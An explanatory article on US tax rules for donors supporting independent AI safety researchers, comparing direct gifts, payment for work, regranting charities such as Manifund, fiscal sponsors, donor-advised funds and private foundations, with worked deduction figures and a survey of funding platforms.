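# Tax-deductible giving versus direct funding of individual AI safety researchers

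## The routes from a donor to a researcher, and what the law allows on each

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some hold no post at a university, company or nonprofit and live on grants, gifts and contract work. A person in the United States who supports one of these researchers through a charity can usually deduct the gift from taxable income, but a person who pays the researcher directly can deduct nothing. Under US tax law, the deduction depends on who has the legal right to decide that the researcher gets the money, even if the same researcher receives it either way.

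Suppose a researcher outside any institution needs $20,000 to live on for several months while finishing a piece of work. A donor who has read the researcher's earlier work and thinks well of it is willing to provide the full amount.

Some people work this way because they have just left a degree or a software job and want a few months to find out whether they are any good at research. Some have a question that no lab or department is hiring for. Others are between jobs, live far from the few cities where the organisations are based, or would rather not work for a company that builds the systems they worry about. The sums are often small compared with institutional grants, so a single private donor can matter a lot.

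### Five routes

Donors can take a charitable deduction only for gifts to qualified organisations. For this donor, that means a 501(c)(3) charity, a US organisation recognised as charitable under that section of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) states in *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* that "Gifts to individuals are not deductible." Under these rules, the $20,000 can reach a researcher in five ways.

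| Route | What happens to the money | Who legally decides where it goes | Can the donor deduct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor sends it to the researcher and requires nothing in return | The donor | No |
| Payment for work | The donor pays the researcher for agreed work | The donor, under a contract | Not as a charitable gift |
| Charity or pooled fund that makes grants to individuals | The donor gives to the charity, whose grantmakers choose among researchers | The charity | Yes |
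| Fiscal sponsor | The donor gives to a 501(c)(3) charity that has taken on the researcher's project and oversees the spending | The sponsor | Yes, if the sponsor really controls the money |
| Donor-advised fund (DAF) | The donor pays into an account at a charity and later recommends grants from it | The charity that holds the account | Yes, on paying in, but the account cannot pay the researcher |

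Regranting platforms such as Manifund are a variant of the third route. On these platforms, a charity gives chosen individuals a budget from which to recommend grants.

### Why a gift to a named person earns no deduction

The tax code allows a deduction for a gift "to or for the use of" a qualified organisation. Money sent straight to a researcher is clearly not a gift "to" a charity. It is less clear whether it could be "for the use of" one if, for example, a charity had endorsed the research and the researcher had promised to spend the money by the charity's guidelines.

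The Supreme Court ruled on almost exactly this arrangement in *Davis v. United States* (1990). Harold and Enid Davis belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and their two sons served as full-time, unpaid missionaries. The Church told the parents how much each son would need, and they paid the money into the sons' personal checking accounts ($3,480.89 in 1980 and $5,653 in 1981). The sons spent it mostly on rent, food, transport and personal needs. Church guidelines limited the money to missionary work, and the sons reported their total expenses every week. The parents claimed a deduction, the IRS refused it, and the Court unanimously sided with the IRS.

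The Court relied on what Congress meant in 1921, when it added the words "for the use of" to the statute. The tax authorities had been refusing deductions for money that donors gave to a trustee to spend on charity, and Congress wanted to allow them. "Use" was then a near-synonym for "trust". The Court therefore held that a gift is for the use of a charity when someone holds it in a legally enforceable trust for that charity, or in a similar legal arrangement. The Davis sons were the only signatories on their accounts. They may have promised their parents to follow the guidelines, but they had no legal obligation to do so, and the Church could not have sued for the money if they had spent it on something else.

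The Court conceded that the statute's wording could also bear the parents' reading. It preferred the IRS's, partly because the IRS had held it since 1923 and partly because the alternative invited abuse: parents could deduct money for their children's personal use, and the IRS would have little hope of checking where it went. The parents had a second argument, that they were covering the costs of volunteer work for the Church. That failed too, since a taxpayer can deduct only the costs of the taxpayer's own volunteering. (A third, that the sons were the Church's agents, came too late for the Court to consider.)

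The donor with $20,000 has a weaker claim to a deduction than the Davises did. In their case, a recognised church requested the money, set the amount and collected the reports. A researcher's promise to work on AI safety and send a monthly update gives no charity legal control over the money.

### Why routing it through a charity may not help

Donors also cannot deduct a gift to a charity if they attach a note asking it to pass the money on to a specific person. *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), the IRS's general guide for donors, rules out deductions for gifts made for a specific person's benefit, usually called earmarked gifts, even when the person is "needy or worthy" and the money goes through a qualified organisation. Moffitt (2012), an official in the IRS chief counsel's office, explained the rule to a congressman whose constituent had asked about giving to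 a church's scholarship fund with the suggestion that it pay the minister's daughter's tuition. The donor can deduct the gift only if the church has full control of the money and discretion over its use.

The IRS's *Letter Ruling Request Regarding a Charitable Contribution* (2002) gives the fullest account of when a gift to a charity counts as a gift to an individual, and reviews forty years of decisions before applying them. One of them, a 1961 ruling, closely resembles the AI safety case. A donor gave money to a university on condition that it pay for one professor's research project, and the university had no say in how to use the money. The IRS treated the university as a conduit and the professor as the real recipient, so the donor got no deduction, even though the university was a charity and research is a charitable purpose.

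Careful wording doesn't make an earmarked gift deductible. In *Tripp v. Commissioner* (1964), a donor to a college wrote that he knew a scholarship gift had to be unspecified to be deductible, then suggested that it might do some good for a Mr Robert F. Roble. The court disallowed the deduction. In *Rev. Rul. 79-81* (1979), the IRS considered payments by sponsors of students at a religious school, who had signed a form saying that the school had sole discretion over the money. But the form and the payment envelopes named the student, and the IRS concluded that the school had no more discretion over these payments than any school has over tuition.

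A donor who names a recipient does not always lose the deduction. In *Peace v. Commissioner* (1964), donors wrote particular missionaries' names on their cheques to a mission fund. They kept their deduction because the fund's stated policy was to pool the money and distribute it at its own discretion, and the court believed that the donors had intended this. These cases are hard to distinguish from the paperwork alone. The outcome seems to depend on what the donor and the charity actually understood would happen.

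In the 2002 ruling, the IRS allowed the donors' deduction, and the case is the most useful model for someone who has a particular researcher in mind. In January, a married couple told a music charity that they would like to support a new work by a certain composer. They gave the charity money in July. The charity promised nothing, and its thank-you letter warned that the money might not support the composer and would not be returned. In November, the charity commissioned the composer for a fee that the couple's gift was large enough to cover. The ruling binds the IRS only towards that couple and is not a precedent, but its reasoning follows the published rulings. A donor may say what they hope for, as long as neither side treats the hope as a commitment.

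The charity receiving the $20,000 must therefore be free to turn the researcher down and spend the money on someone else. If everyone involved knows it never would, the donor's position looks more like that of the professor's benefactor than that of the composer's.

### Fiscal sponsorship

Giving through a fiscal sponsor falls between letting grantmakers choose freely and giving to a named person. A fiscal sponsor is a 501(c)(3) charity that takes on a project with no charitable status of its own, receives deductible gifts for it and is responsible for how the money is spent. *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a guide from the business law clinic at Northeastern University School of Law, describes the two common forms, known as Model A and Model C.

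In Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor. The researcher would normally be the sponsor's employee, the sponsor would own the project's assets and take on its liabilities, and the sponsor's board could change the project's direction. In Model C, the researcher stays separate and receives the money under a grant agreement, but the sponsor remains responsible for ensuring that it is used for charitable purposes. Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance. The guide puts typical fees at 10–15% for Model A ($2,000–3,000 on $20,000) and 4–9% for Model C ($800–1,800).

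The same control test applies to gifts for a chosen project. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), a US charity raised money for a specific project of a foreign organisation. Donors could deduct their gifts because the charity had reviewed the project, approved it as furthering its own purposes, and kept control and discretion over the money. Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* advises foundations to make the grant to the sponsor and restrict it to the project's charitable purposes. If the funder instead requires the sponsor to pass the money to the person running the project, the sponsor becomes a mere conduit. The same advice applies to individual donors.

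This distinction is easy to respect when a project has thirty people but hard to draw when it has one, because "for research on detecting deception in language models, as carried out by this sponsor's project" and "for the researcher" may describe the same $20,000. The donor's protection is a sponsor that assessed the work before accepting it, has a written agreement, and would stop paying if the researcher switched to something uncharitable. A donor who can't find evidence of any of this should be wary of the deduction, even if the receipt looks valid.

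### Donor-advised funds

Many donors already have money in a DAF and might want to send $20,000 of it to a researcher, which the law all but forbids. They took the deduction when they paid in, based on a written acknowledgment that the charity holding the account has exclusive legal control over the assets.

The rule is section 4966 of the tax code, in the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023). A DAF, by its definition, is a fund or account with three features:

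- it is "separately identified by reference to contributions of a donor or donors";
- a sponsoring organisation, meaning the charity that maintains it, owns and controls it;
- a donor, or someone the donor has appointed, has or reasonably expects to have advisory privileges over its distributions or investments, by reason of being a donor.

Any distribution from a donor-advised fund to a natural person is a "taxable distribution", however charitable its purpose. The sponsoring charity owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and any manager who agreed to the payment knowing it was taxable owes 5%, up to $10,000 per distribution. On our $20,000, the charity would owe $4,000 and the manager $1,000. The donor owes neither tax but can't make the charity pay out, and the charity will decline because of the 20% tax.

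A DAF's payments to ordinary public charities are not subject to the tax, so the money can still reach individuals through a charity. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, a DAF may not write a cheque to a university for the benefit of a specified person, but it may fund a university or similar body that selects the individuals without the donor's involvement. A DAF grant to a pooled fund that takes applications from AI safety researchers meets this condition.

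The statute also has an exception for grants "for travel, study, or other similar purposes". A fund whose donors advise on which individuals receive such grants does not count as a DAF if it meets three conditions. The donors must give this advice only as members of a committee whose members the sponsoring charity alone appoints. The donors and people related to them must not control the committee, directly or indirectly. The fund must award every grant on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, under a procedure that the charity's board approved in advance and that meets standards borrowed from the private foundation rules described below. A donor could use the exception to help set up a research fellowship and hold a minority of the committee's seats, but it is of little use for paying one person the donor has already picked.

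In November 2023 the Treasury and the IRS proposed detailed regulations under section 4966. The Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* still listed them as unfinished in May 2026, although EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) noted that they had stayed on the government's work plan when other items on donor advised funds were removed. Taxpayers may rely on the proposed text until the regulations are final.

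The proposal covers DAF grants that reach an individual through an intermediary. If a series of distributions is made under a plan and produces a result at odds with the purpose of section 4966, the IRS would treat the series as a single distribution. In the Federal Register's example, a DAF pays Charity X on the donor's advice, and the donor or the sponsoring charity arranges for Charity X to pay an individual whom the donor recommended. That is a taxable distribution to the individual. A DAF grant to a pooled fund that later picks the same researcher on its own judgement does not look like such a plan, because neither the donor nor the sponsoring charity arranged the payment. A DAF grant to the fiscal sponsor of a one-person project, which the donor chose for that person, comes closer to the example.

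Fiscal sponsors also worry that the accounts they keep for projects may count as DAFs. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship & Proposed DAF Regs?* points out that this could already happen, for instance where one donor starts and funds a project and advises on the grants it makes to others. Adler & Colvin's *Proposed Regulations on Donor Advised Funds* (2024), from a law firm that works with nonprofits, warns that many more projects could fall under the definition if the proposal takes effect as written. One reason is that anyone who establishes a fund and advises on its distributions would count as a donor's adviser, even if they gave no money. A researcher who opens a project account at a sponsor, raises money for it and recommends how to spend it might well fit. That would be serious, because existing law treats the whole of any grant or pay from a DAF to such an adviser as an improper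 benefit. Advice that someone gives purely as the sponsor's employee would not count, which favours Model A.

### Private foundations

A private foundation, typically a charity that one family or company has endowed, can pay individuals directly if the IRS approves its grant procedure first. Under section 4945(g), it must choose recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, and the grant must be of a permitted kind. The kind that suits research well is a grant to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or improve a scientific skill. According to IRS training material, any grant the foundation makes before approval is a taxable expenditure, even if it meets every other condition. The approval covers the foundation's whole procedure, so later grants need no new application unless the procedure changes materially. The IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants* lists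 the form to file (Form 8940) and the records to keep, including any relationship between the foundation and the recipient. This route is a real option for a donor who already has a foundation, but setting one up to give away $20,000 once would make little sense. Public charities need no such approval and have more latitude in funding individuals, as Candid's *The Fine Print* observes of community foundations, which is why the pooled funds in this field can pay researchers.

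### Donors outside the United States

Other countries tie tax relief to their own lists of approved organisations, so a donor has to start from the local list. In the United Kingdom, the main relief is Gift Aid, which lets a recognised charity reclaim 25p from the government for each £1 a taxpayer gives. A gift to an individual researcher does not qualify. In the Netherlands, donors can deduct gifts to organisations with ANBI status. Neither system automatically recognises the other's charities. PauseAI, a campaign group with ANBI status, tells its British supporters that direct donations to it earn no Gift Aid and refers them to the Charities Aid Foundation, a UK charity that passes gifts on abroad. British and Dutch donors should therefore expect no relief at home for giving to an American 501(c)(3) platform, unless a local charity receives the gift and makes the grant itself.

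## Working out what the deduction is worth

A deduction reduces a donor's taxable income. A $20,000 gift to charity saves the donor at most $20,000 multiplied by the tax rate on their last dollars of income. Most donors save less than that, and some save almost nothing. The researcher's taxes also affect the comparison, because a grant from a charity normally counts as income and a true gift does not.

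### What the donor saves

Each year, US taxpayers either itemise, listing actual deductions such as charitable gifts, mortgage interest and state taxes, or take a fixed standard deduction. For 2026 the standard deduction is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly, according to the IRS (2026) guide to withholding and estimated tax. A single donor with nothing else to itemise gains nothing from the first $16,100 of deductible gifts, because the standard deduction was available anyway. State and local taxes often cover that first $16,100. Itemisers can deduct up to $40,400 of these taxes, but the limit shrinks for incomes above $505,000, to as little as $10,000.

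Since the start of 2026, itemisers can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income, which is roughly their total income before the standard or itemised deductions. *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA*, a guide to the new rules by the law firm Taft, gives the example of a donor with an income of $400,000 who gives $20,000 and can deduct $18,000. Taylor's *Ask the Editor, March 20* explains that the donor can generally never deduct the other $2,000, unless they are also carrying other gifts forward from that year.

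Each deducted dollar saves the donor tax at their top rate. For a single person in 2026, the IRS (2025) lists rates of 22% on taxable income over $50,400, 24% over $105,700, 32% over $201,775, 35% over $256,225 and 37% over $640,600. People in the 37% bracket save less than 37%, because they must reduce their itemised deductions by 5.4% of the total or 5.4% of their income above the threshold, whichever is smaller. A $1,000 deduction usually shrinks to $946, which saves $350. Donors may have heard of this as the "35% cap". It limits what each deducted dollar is worth, not how much of their income they can give away.

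Donors who take the standard deduction can now also deduct up to $1,000 in charitable gifts, or $2,000 for a couple. The IRS allows this only for cash given during the year. Stock, unused deductions carried over from earlier years, and payments into a DAF do not count.

The table applies these rules to a single donor who gives $20,000 in cash directly to a charity, makes no other charitable gifts that year and pays only federal tax.

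| Donor's income | Lost to the 0.5% floor | Saving if the donor itemises anyway | Saving with nothing else to itemise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 | $4,290 (21% of the gift) | $748 (4%) |
| $250,000 | $1,250 | $6,000 (30%) | $848 (4%) |
| $400,000 | $2,000 | $6,300 (32%) | $665 (3%) |
| $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $5,250 (26%) | $370 (2%) |

The difference between the last two columns is much larger than the difference between most of the rows. A well-paid engineer who rents in a state without an income tax may save a few hundred dollars on a gift that would save a colleague in California several thousand. Because of the floor, the donor earning $1 million saves less than the one earning $400,000. If the richer donor also gives enough to other charities to use up the floor, the whole $20,000 is deductible and saves $7,000.

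Each year, donors can deduct cash gifts to public charities up to 60% of their income and gifts of appreciated stock up to 30%, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a magazine for accountants. They can carry any excess forward for up to five years. A $20,000 gift rarely comes near either limit.

### Bunching gifts and giving stock

Donors whose deductions fall short of the standard deduction can combine several years' gifts into one. Kaufman's *Long-term Donation Bunching?* (2019) uses the example of a donor with an income of $100,000 who gives away $10,000 a year. Under the rules of the time, giving $20,000 every two years would make 40% of the money deductible, and giving $60,000 every six years would make 80% deductible.

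Bunching two years of gifts into one gains the donor less under the 2026 figures. A single donor in that position with nothing else to itemise saves $220 a year from the small deduction for non-itemisers, or $440 over two years. Giving $20,000 in one of the two years saves $748, so bunching gains the donor about $300. Giving $60,000 at once saves roughly $8,600, compared with $1,320 for six annual gifts.

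Kaufman nevertheless argues against saving up for years. People's priorities change, and in a small sample of people involved in effective altruism in 2013, about half had left the movement five years later. A donor who waits in order to save tax might never make the gift at all. Paying several years' gifts into a DAF at the start, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) suggests, removes this risk because the donor can't take the money back.

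Stock that has risen in value is usually better to give to charity than cash. Suppose a donor paid $1,000 for shares now worth $20,000. Selling them could trigger a 23.8% tax on the gain, or $4,522. That rate combines the top capital gains rate of 20% with a 3.8% tax on investment income that applies to single people with incomes above $200,000. If the donor gives the shares to a charity instead, nobody pays this tax, and a donor who has held them for more than a year can generally deduct their full market value.

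### What the researcher keeps

A researcher normally owes income tax on a grant. Some researchers also owe self-employment tax, which is 15.3% of most of their net earnings. But the tax code excludes true gifts from the recipient's income.

Whether something counts as a true gift depends on the giver's reasons. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960). Duberstein, who ran a metal company, gave a business contact named Berman the names of potential customers. Berman insisted on giving him a Cadillac in thanks, and Berman's company deducted the car as a business expense. The Tax Court found that the car was payment for the names, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand, although Berman had owed Duberstein nothing and Duberstein said he had not expected to be paid.

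The Court said that a gift, for tax purposes, comes from "detached and disinterested generosity" or from motives such as affection, respect, admiration or charity. Judges must look for the dominant reason for the payment. The question isn't settled by the giver calling it a gift or by the parties' hopes about how the IRS will treat it.

Under the opinion, a payment in return for services is not a gift, even if the payer gains nothing financially from them. A donor who asks for a finished paper by June, or releases each month's money only after seeing progress, may want nothing except a safer world, but the money still looks like a fee for work, and the researcher would owe tax on it. Money given out of respect for what the researcher has already done looks more like a gift, since the Court listed respect and admiration among the motives for one.

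In the second dispute, Trinity Church in New York voted $20,000 to Stanton, its departing comptroller, "in appreciation of the services rendered", but some of the directors later testified that everyone had liked him and wanted to make him a gift. The trial judge declared the money a gift, and the Supreme Court sent the case back because that finding was too bare to review. It also rejected the government's request for a firmer test and left such cases to the judgement of whoever hears the facts. So nobody can promise a researcher that a payment will count as a gift. An unconditional payment from someone with no business connection to the researcher seems fairly safe, but a stipend tied to milestones does not. If the donor is the researcher's employer, the payment is almost certainly income. *A Call to "Detach" from the Strict Interpretation of the Duberstein Standard*, a law journal article,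 points out that the exclusion for gifts does not generally cover those from an employer to an employee.

### Gift tax

The US gift tax falls on the giver, and very few people ever pay it. In 2026 a donor can give any one person $19,000 without reporting it. A donor who gives $20,000 must file a gift tax return but owes no tax, because the extra $1,000 is deducted from a $15 million lifetime exemption that also covers the donor's estate. The donor could avoid filing by sending half in December and half in January, assuming no other gifts to the same researcher in either year.

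### Comparing the routes

Untaxed gifts can make up for a lost deduction. Elmore argued this in *Funding AI Safety political advocacy in the US* (2023), after a year of living on donations and grants as an independent AI safety campaigner. Elmore wrote that gifts left the recipient better off than grants did, and that small donors who take the standard deduction had little tax relief to lose by giving directly. Bypassing the charity also saved its overheads.

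Whether this holds for a particular donor depends on three numbers:

- *f*, the share of the donation that the charity takes as a fee;
- *r*, the share of the grant that the researcher pays in tax;
- *t*, the share of the donation that the donor gets back in tax savings.

Someone who donates $1 to a charity is really out of pocket by 1 − t. The charity passes on 1 − f, and the researcher keeps 1 − r of that. For each $1 of after-tax cost to the donor, the researcher ends up with:

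**(1 − f)(1 − r) / (1 − t)**

A direct gift delivers exactly 1. Payment for work delivers 1 − r.

If the fee is 5%, the researcher pays 25% in tax and the deduction saves the donor 35%, the charity route delivers $1.10 for each dollar it costs the donor after the tax saving. A direct gift delivers $1.00, and payment for work delivers $0.75. If the donor saves nothing, the charity route delivers only $0.71. The charity route matches a direct gift when the donor saves about 29%.

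In the original case, suppose the researcher needs $20,000 after tax. A direct gift costs the donor $20,000, and paying the researcher for work costs $26,667. The donor has to give $28,070 through the charity, which costs $18,246 after a 35% tax saving or the full $28,070 without one.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Researcher keeps, per $1 of after-tax cost | Tax saving at which charity matches a direct gift |
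|---|---|---|
| Base case: 5% fee, 25% researcher's tax, 35% donor's saving | $1.10 | 29% |
| Donor saves nothing | $0.71 | 29% |
| Researcher's tax is 15% | $1.24 | 19% |
| Researcher's tax is 35% | $0.95 | 38% |
| Fee is 10% | $1.04 | 33% |
| Donor gives stock with almost no cost basis | $1.73 | 5% |

The donor's tax saving affects the result most, and the fee least. For a single $20,000 cash gift, the savings worked out earlier are mostly too small to give the charity route much advantage. Through a charity, an itemiser earning $100,000 gets $0.91 to the researcher per dollar, compared with $1.04 for one earning $400,000 and $0.97 for one earning $1 million. Differences this small probably shouldn't decide the choice. For donors with nothing else to itemise, the figure is about $0.74, so direct giving is clearly better. State tax relief can favour the charity route, as it raises some donors'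 total savings above 40%.

The researcher's tax rate is easy to get wrong because it depends on their other income that year, so the donor may have to ask. Someone whose only income for the year is a $20,000 grant would pay about 2% of it in income tax, because the standard deduction covers the first $16,100. If they also owe self-employment tax, the total would be around 15%. A researcher who left a well-paid job in September could easily pay more than 25% on a grant that arrives in October.

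Donating stock changes the comparison more than anything except an employer match. The $1.73 figure applies if the donor would otherwise have sold the shares, paid 23.8% tax on nearly their whole value and given away the cash. The donor could instead give the shares to the researcher, who would take over the donor's original cost for tax purposes and pay the gains tax on selling. If the researcher's rate on the gain is 15%, this delivers about $1.12 per dollar, which is more than giving cash but well short of the charity route.

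All of these figures depend on the charity funding the same researcher, though it must be free to decline. They also depend on the direct payment being a gift. If the IRS decided it was pay, the researcher would keep $0.75 instead of $1, and the charity route would do better whenever the donor's tax saving exceeded the charity's fee.

### Employer matching

An employer match is money or stock that a company adds to an employee's donation. The largest one in this field is at Anthropic, an AI company that makes Claude and went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. The higher rate reportedly went to people who had joined by 2024 and covered up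 to half of their equity, while the match for later hires reportedly stops at a quarter.

If the matching shares go to the same charity and on to the same researcher, a one-for-one match doubles the ratio and a three-for-one match quadruples it.

| | No match | One for one | Three for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, donor saves 35% | $1.10 | $2.19 | $4.38 |
| Stock with almost no cost basis, donor saves 35% | $1.73 | $3.46 | $6.92 |
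| Donor saves nothing | $0.71 | $1.43 | $2.85 |

With a match available, giving through a charity beats a direct gift even for a donor who gets no deduction. The Anthropic scheme pays in stock, so the middle row applies to the company's employees. Much of the pledged equity is promised to 501(c)(3) charities, and some of it will be held in donor-advised funds (DAFs). An employee should assume that a gift to an individual earns no match unless the plan's rules allow one, and should check those rules before counting on a match for a fiscal sponsor or a small regranting platform. The first column applies again to shares beyond the matching limit.

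Most of this stock is still under a lockup, which lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. A researcher who needs rent money in January will therefore need someone to give cash.

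### Splitting the budget before paying into a DAF

Donors who want a deduction for 2026 have to give by 31 December. A donor-advised fund (DAF) lets them meet that deadline and choose the charities later. But a DAF can't pay individuals, so before contributing, donors have to decide how much to keep for direct gifts.

Putting too little into a DAF is easier to correct than putting in too much. A donor who keeps back too much can still give the rest to a charity next year and deduct it then, perhaps at a lower tax rate. But money already in the DAF can't be taken back, even if a promising researcher writes in March asking for $20,000. This is a reason to keep a little more outside the DAF than seems necessary, at least for donors who trust themselves to give it away.

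A donor with both savings and appreciated shares usually does better by putting the shares in the DAF and keeping the cash for individuals, because donating shares to charity brings a larger tax benefit than donating cash. Donors who bunch their giving can also make direct gifts in the years when they take the standard deduction, since giving that money to charity in those years would have brought little or no tax relief.

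## Giving through a charity that funds individuals

A donor who wants the deduction needs a charity that is willing to fund individuals but free to turn down any of them. Manifund, a US public charity whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, makes many such grants. Its donors can let someone else choose the researcher, but choosing one themselves raises a tax question that nobody seems to have settled.

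### How a gift moves through Manifund

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety since Austin Chen founded the charity in 2023. It also hosts public proposals, which any donor can fund. If the donor with $20,000 uses the regranting programme, the money moves in five steps:

1. The donor gives the money to Manifund and can deduct it. The donor then assigns it to the programme as a whole or to a regrantor they trust.
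2. The regrantor chooses a researcher, often after a conversation, and publishes the reasons along with the researcher's name and the amount.
3. The researcher signs a grant agreement.
4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission.
5. Manifund credits the researcher's account on its site, and the researcher withdraws the money.

When Manifund launched its regranting programme, it expected most regrants to take less than two weeks. By 2025, it could get money into a bank account less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation when necessary. It asks donors for 5% towards its running costs, or $1,000 on this gift. Manifund's *Ways to give* explains that the charity prefers taking a cut of donations to fundraising separately because donors' willingness to pay shows whether its work is worth the cost.

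Manifund's *Grant Agreement* requires the researcher to spend the money only on the project described, return anything left over, and report on progress if asked. Manifund can stop paying if it reasonably considers progress unsatisfactory. All grant information is public, so a researcher who wants privacy needs another source of funding.

Most regrants are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 made between April 2025 and June 2026, worth about $2 million in total. Half were for about $6,000 or less, and only about one in five reached $20,000. The regrants included $38,000 for one person's general career support, $32,000 for a three-month move into safety research and $500 for emergency travel to a conference. Much of the money went to organisations rather than individuals, including a combined $765,000 to four of them.

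Manifund as a whole moves more money than its regrantors direct. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports about $5.9 million for 144 projects in 2025, and $7.05 million for about 167 projects in 2026 up to 1 November. One outside fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, accounted for $2.77 million of the 2026 total. According to Manifund, regrantors directed $5.64 million from the programme's start to late November.

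The case for regranting is that researchers know people whom professional grantmakers never meet. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. But the results depend heavily on whom Manifund picks as regrantors. A commenter on the 2023 launch objected that Chen's wife, who was helping to build the site, had received a $50,000 budget despite having no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that the two of them had budgets so they could test the site as users, and invited critics to judge the grants themselves.

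### Donors who regrant their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people with at least $50,000 to donate that year to become "self-funded" regrantors. These donors find the researchers and recommend the amounts, while Manifund gets the agreements signed and makes the payments. The donors can also lend to companies or invest in them, and any proceeds normally go back to their Manifund account.

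Manifund hopes this will appeal to people at AI companies, many of whom made good regrants before they had much money of their own. It is asking them to fund part of their own budgets, and tried the idea with Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher who had asked Chen for help with the logistics of very small grants. By July 2026, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work. Applications were still open, and Gao wanted ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support.

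Paying people is harder than it sounds. After running the first round of ACX Grants in 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that "Sending money is terrible" and had Manifund handle the payouts in later rounds.

#### Who has the final decision

Manifund's terms leave the final decision with the charity. The researcher signs an agreement stating that "The Charity has not yet decided to give this grant." The agreement describes the grant as a recommendation, which Manifund may turn down after the researcher signs if the project does not fit its mission. Manifund may also veto any grant for any reason, though it "will strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". Donors who put money into a regrantor's budget have no veto.

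On paper, this looks like the arrangement that allowed the composer's supporters to deduct their gifts. A charity may take expert advice, so deferring to a regrantor doesn't by itself make it a conduit. The deduction is harder to defend when the regrantor is also the donor. Evidence that Manifund has sometimes refused such donors would support it better than the wording of the agreement.

#### Whether the donor's budget is a DAF

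If a donor's budget at Manifund counted as a DAF, Manifund would owe the 20% tax on every payment from that budget to a researcher. Neither Manifund's public terms nor any IRS ruling appears to settle whether such a budget counts as a DAF.

A self-funded budget seems to come close to the legal definition. The charity owns the money, one donor supplied it, and that donor expects to advise on where it goes. The definition also requires Manifund to identify the budget by reference to the donor's contributions, and an account in the donor's name suggests that it does. Other charities treat similar arrangements as DAFs. PayPal Giving Fund's *Donor Account Policy* applies the term to accounts in which the fund holds gifts until the donor recommends a charity. Endaoment's *Fund Agreement*, from another charity that offers DAFs, allows a different structure when no donor meets its majority-contribution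 rule, but a fully self-funded regrantor has contributed everything. These policies don't bind Manifund or the IRS.

Manifund presents self-funded regranting as an alternative to a DAF, which suggests that it sees the two as legally different. It may have a good argument that it hasn't published. A donor should ask for it before contributing, and check that the receipt would also satisfy the rule for gifts to a DAF. A gift to the general programme carries much less of this risk because the donor gives up any say over the recipients. The risk is somewhere in between for a donor who adds money to an account and then assigns it to a single project.

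Chen has said that donors who already have a DAF elsewhere need a 501(c)(3) sponsor like Manifund to reach some recipients. A DAF grant to Manifund's general programme should be fine. But if the donor arranges for Manifund to pass the money to a chosen researcher, the two payments look very much like the taxable example in the proposed regulations.

### Other charities and platforms

The table compares Manifund with the alternatives as of late 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale this year, is more relevant to researchers than to donors.

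| Route | Who chooses the researcher | Fee | Time to a decision | Grants to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | A regrantor or the donor, subject to Manifund's approval | 5% | Days to about two weeks | Yes, most of them small |
| Transformative AI Fund | The fund's staff | None stated at launch | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Yes, typically $10,000–150,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | The donor, with advice from evaluators | 5% on top of grants | About two months in the first round | Yes |
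| BlueDot Impact | BlueDot's staff | Not listed as taking donations | 5 days for small grants, about 2 weeks for larger ones | Yes, up to $200,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor that the researcher finds | The donor chooses a project, and the sponsor controls the money | Typically 4–15% | Depends on the sponsor | Only if the sponsor accepts the project |

The Transformative AI Fund is the simplest choice for a donor who doesn't want to choose which individuals to fund. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), launched it in August 2026 with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million. Individuals can apply at any time. The fund has almost no record yet. By 1 November it had published no grants, and it had promised its first report by the end of the year.

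Lightcone Commons is a platform for people giving away at least $100,000 a year. Oliver Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, announced it in July 2026. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that donors can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious. The platform's organizers expected the first round to distribute about $45 million. They hope to move to monthly rounds, which Habryka thinks could cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

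According to Lightcone Commons, funders keep "full control over their funds". A donor who really keeps full control gets no deduction, so someone using the platform to support an individual should find out which charity will receive the money and whether it can refuse to make the grant.

BlueDot's money comes mainly from large donors. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in AI safety, gave it $25.6 million over three years. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, nearly all of it this year. Most were "rapid grants", which averaged about $3,000 and can reach $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot will pay for living costs. Its Career Transition Grants start at $20,000. The researcher who needs $20,000 could apply to BlueDot and get an answer within about two weeks, before the donor has worked out the tax. If BlueDot funds the researcher,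 the donor can give the money to someone else.

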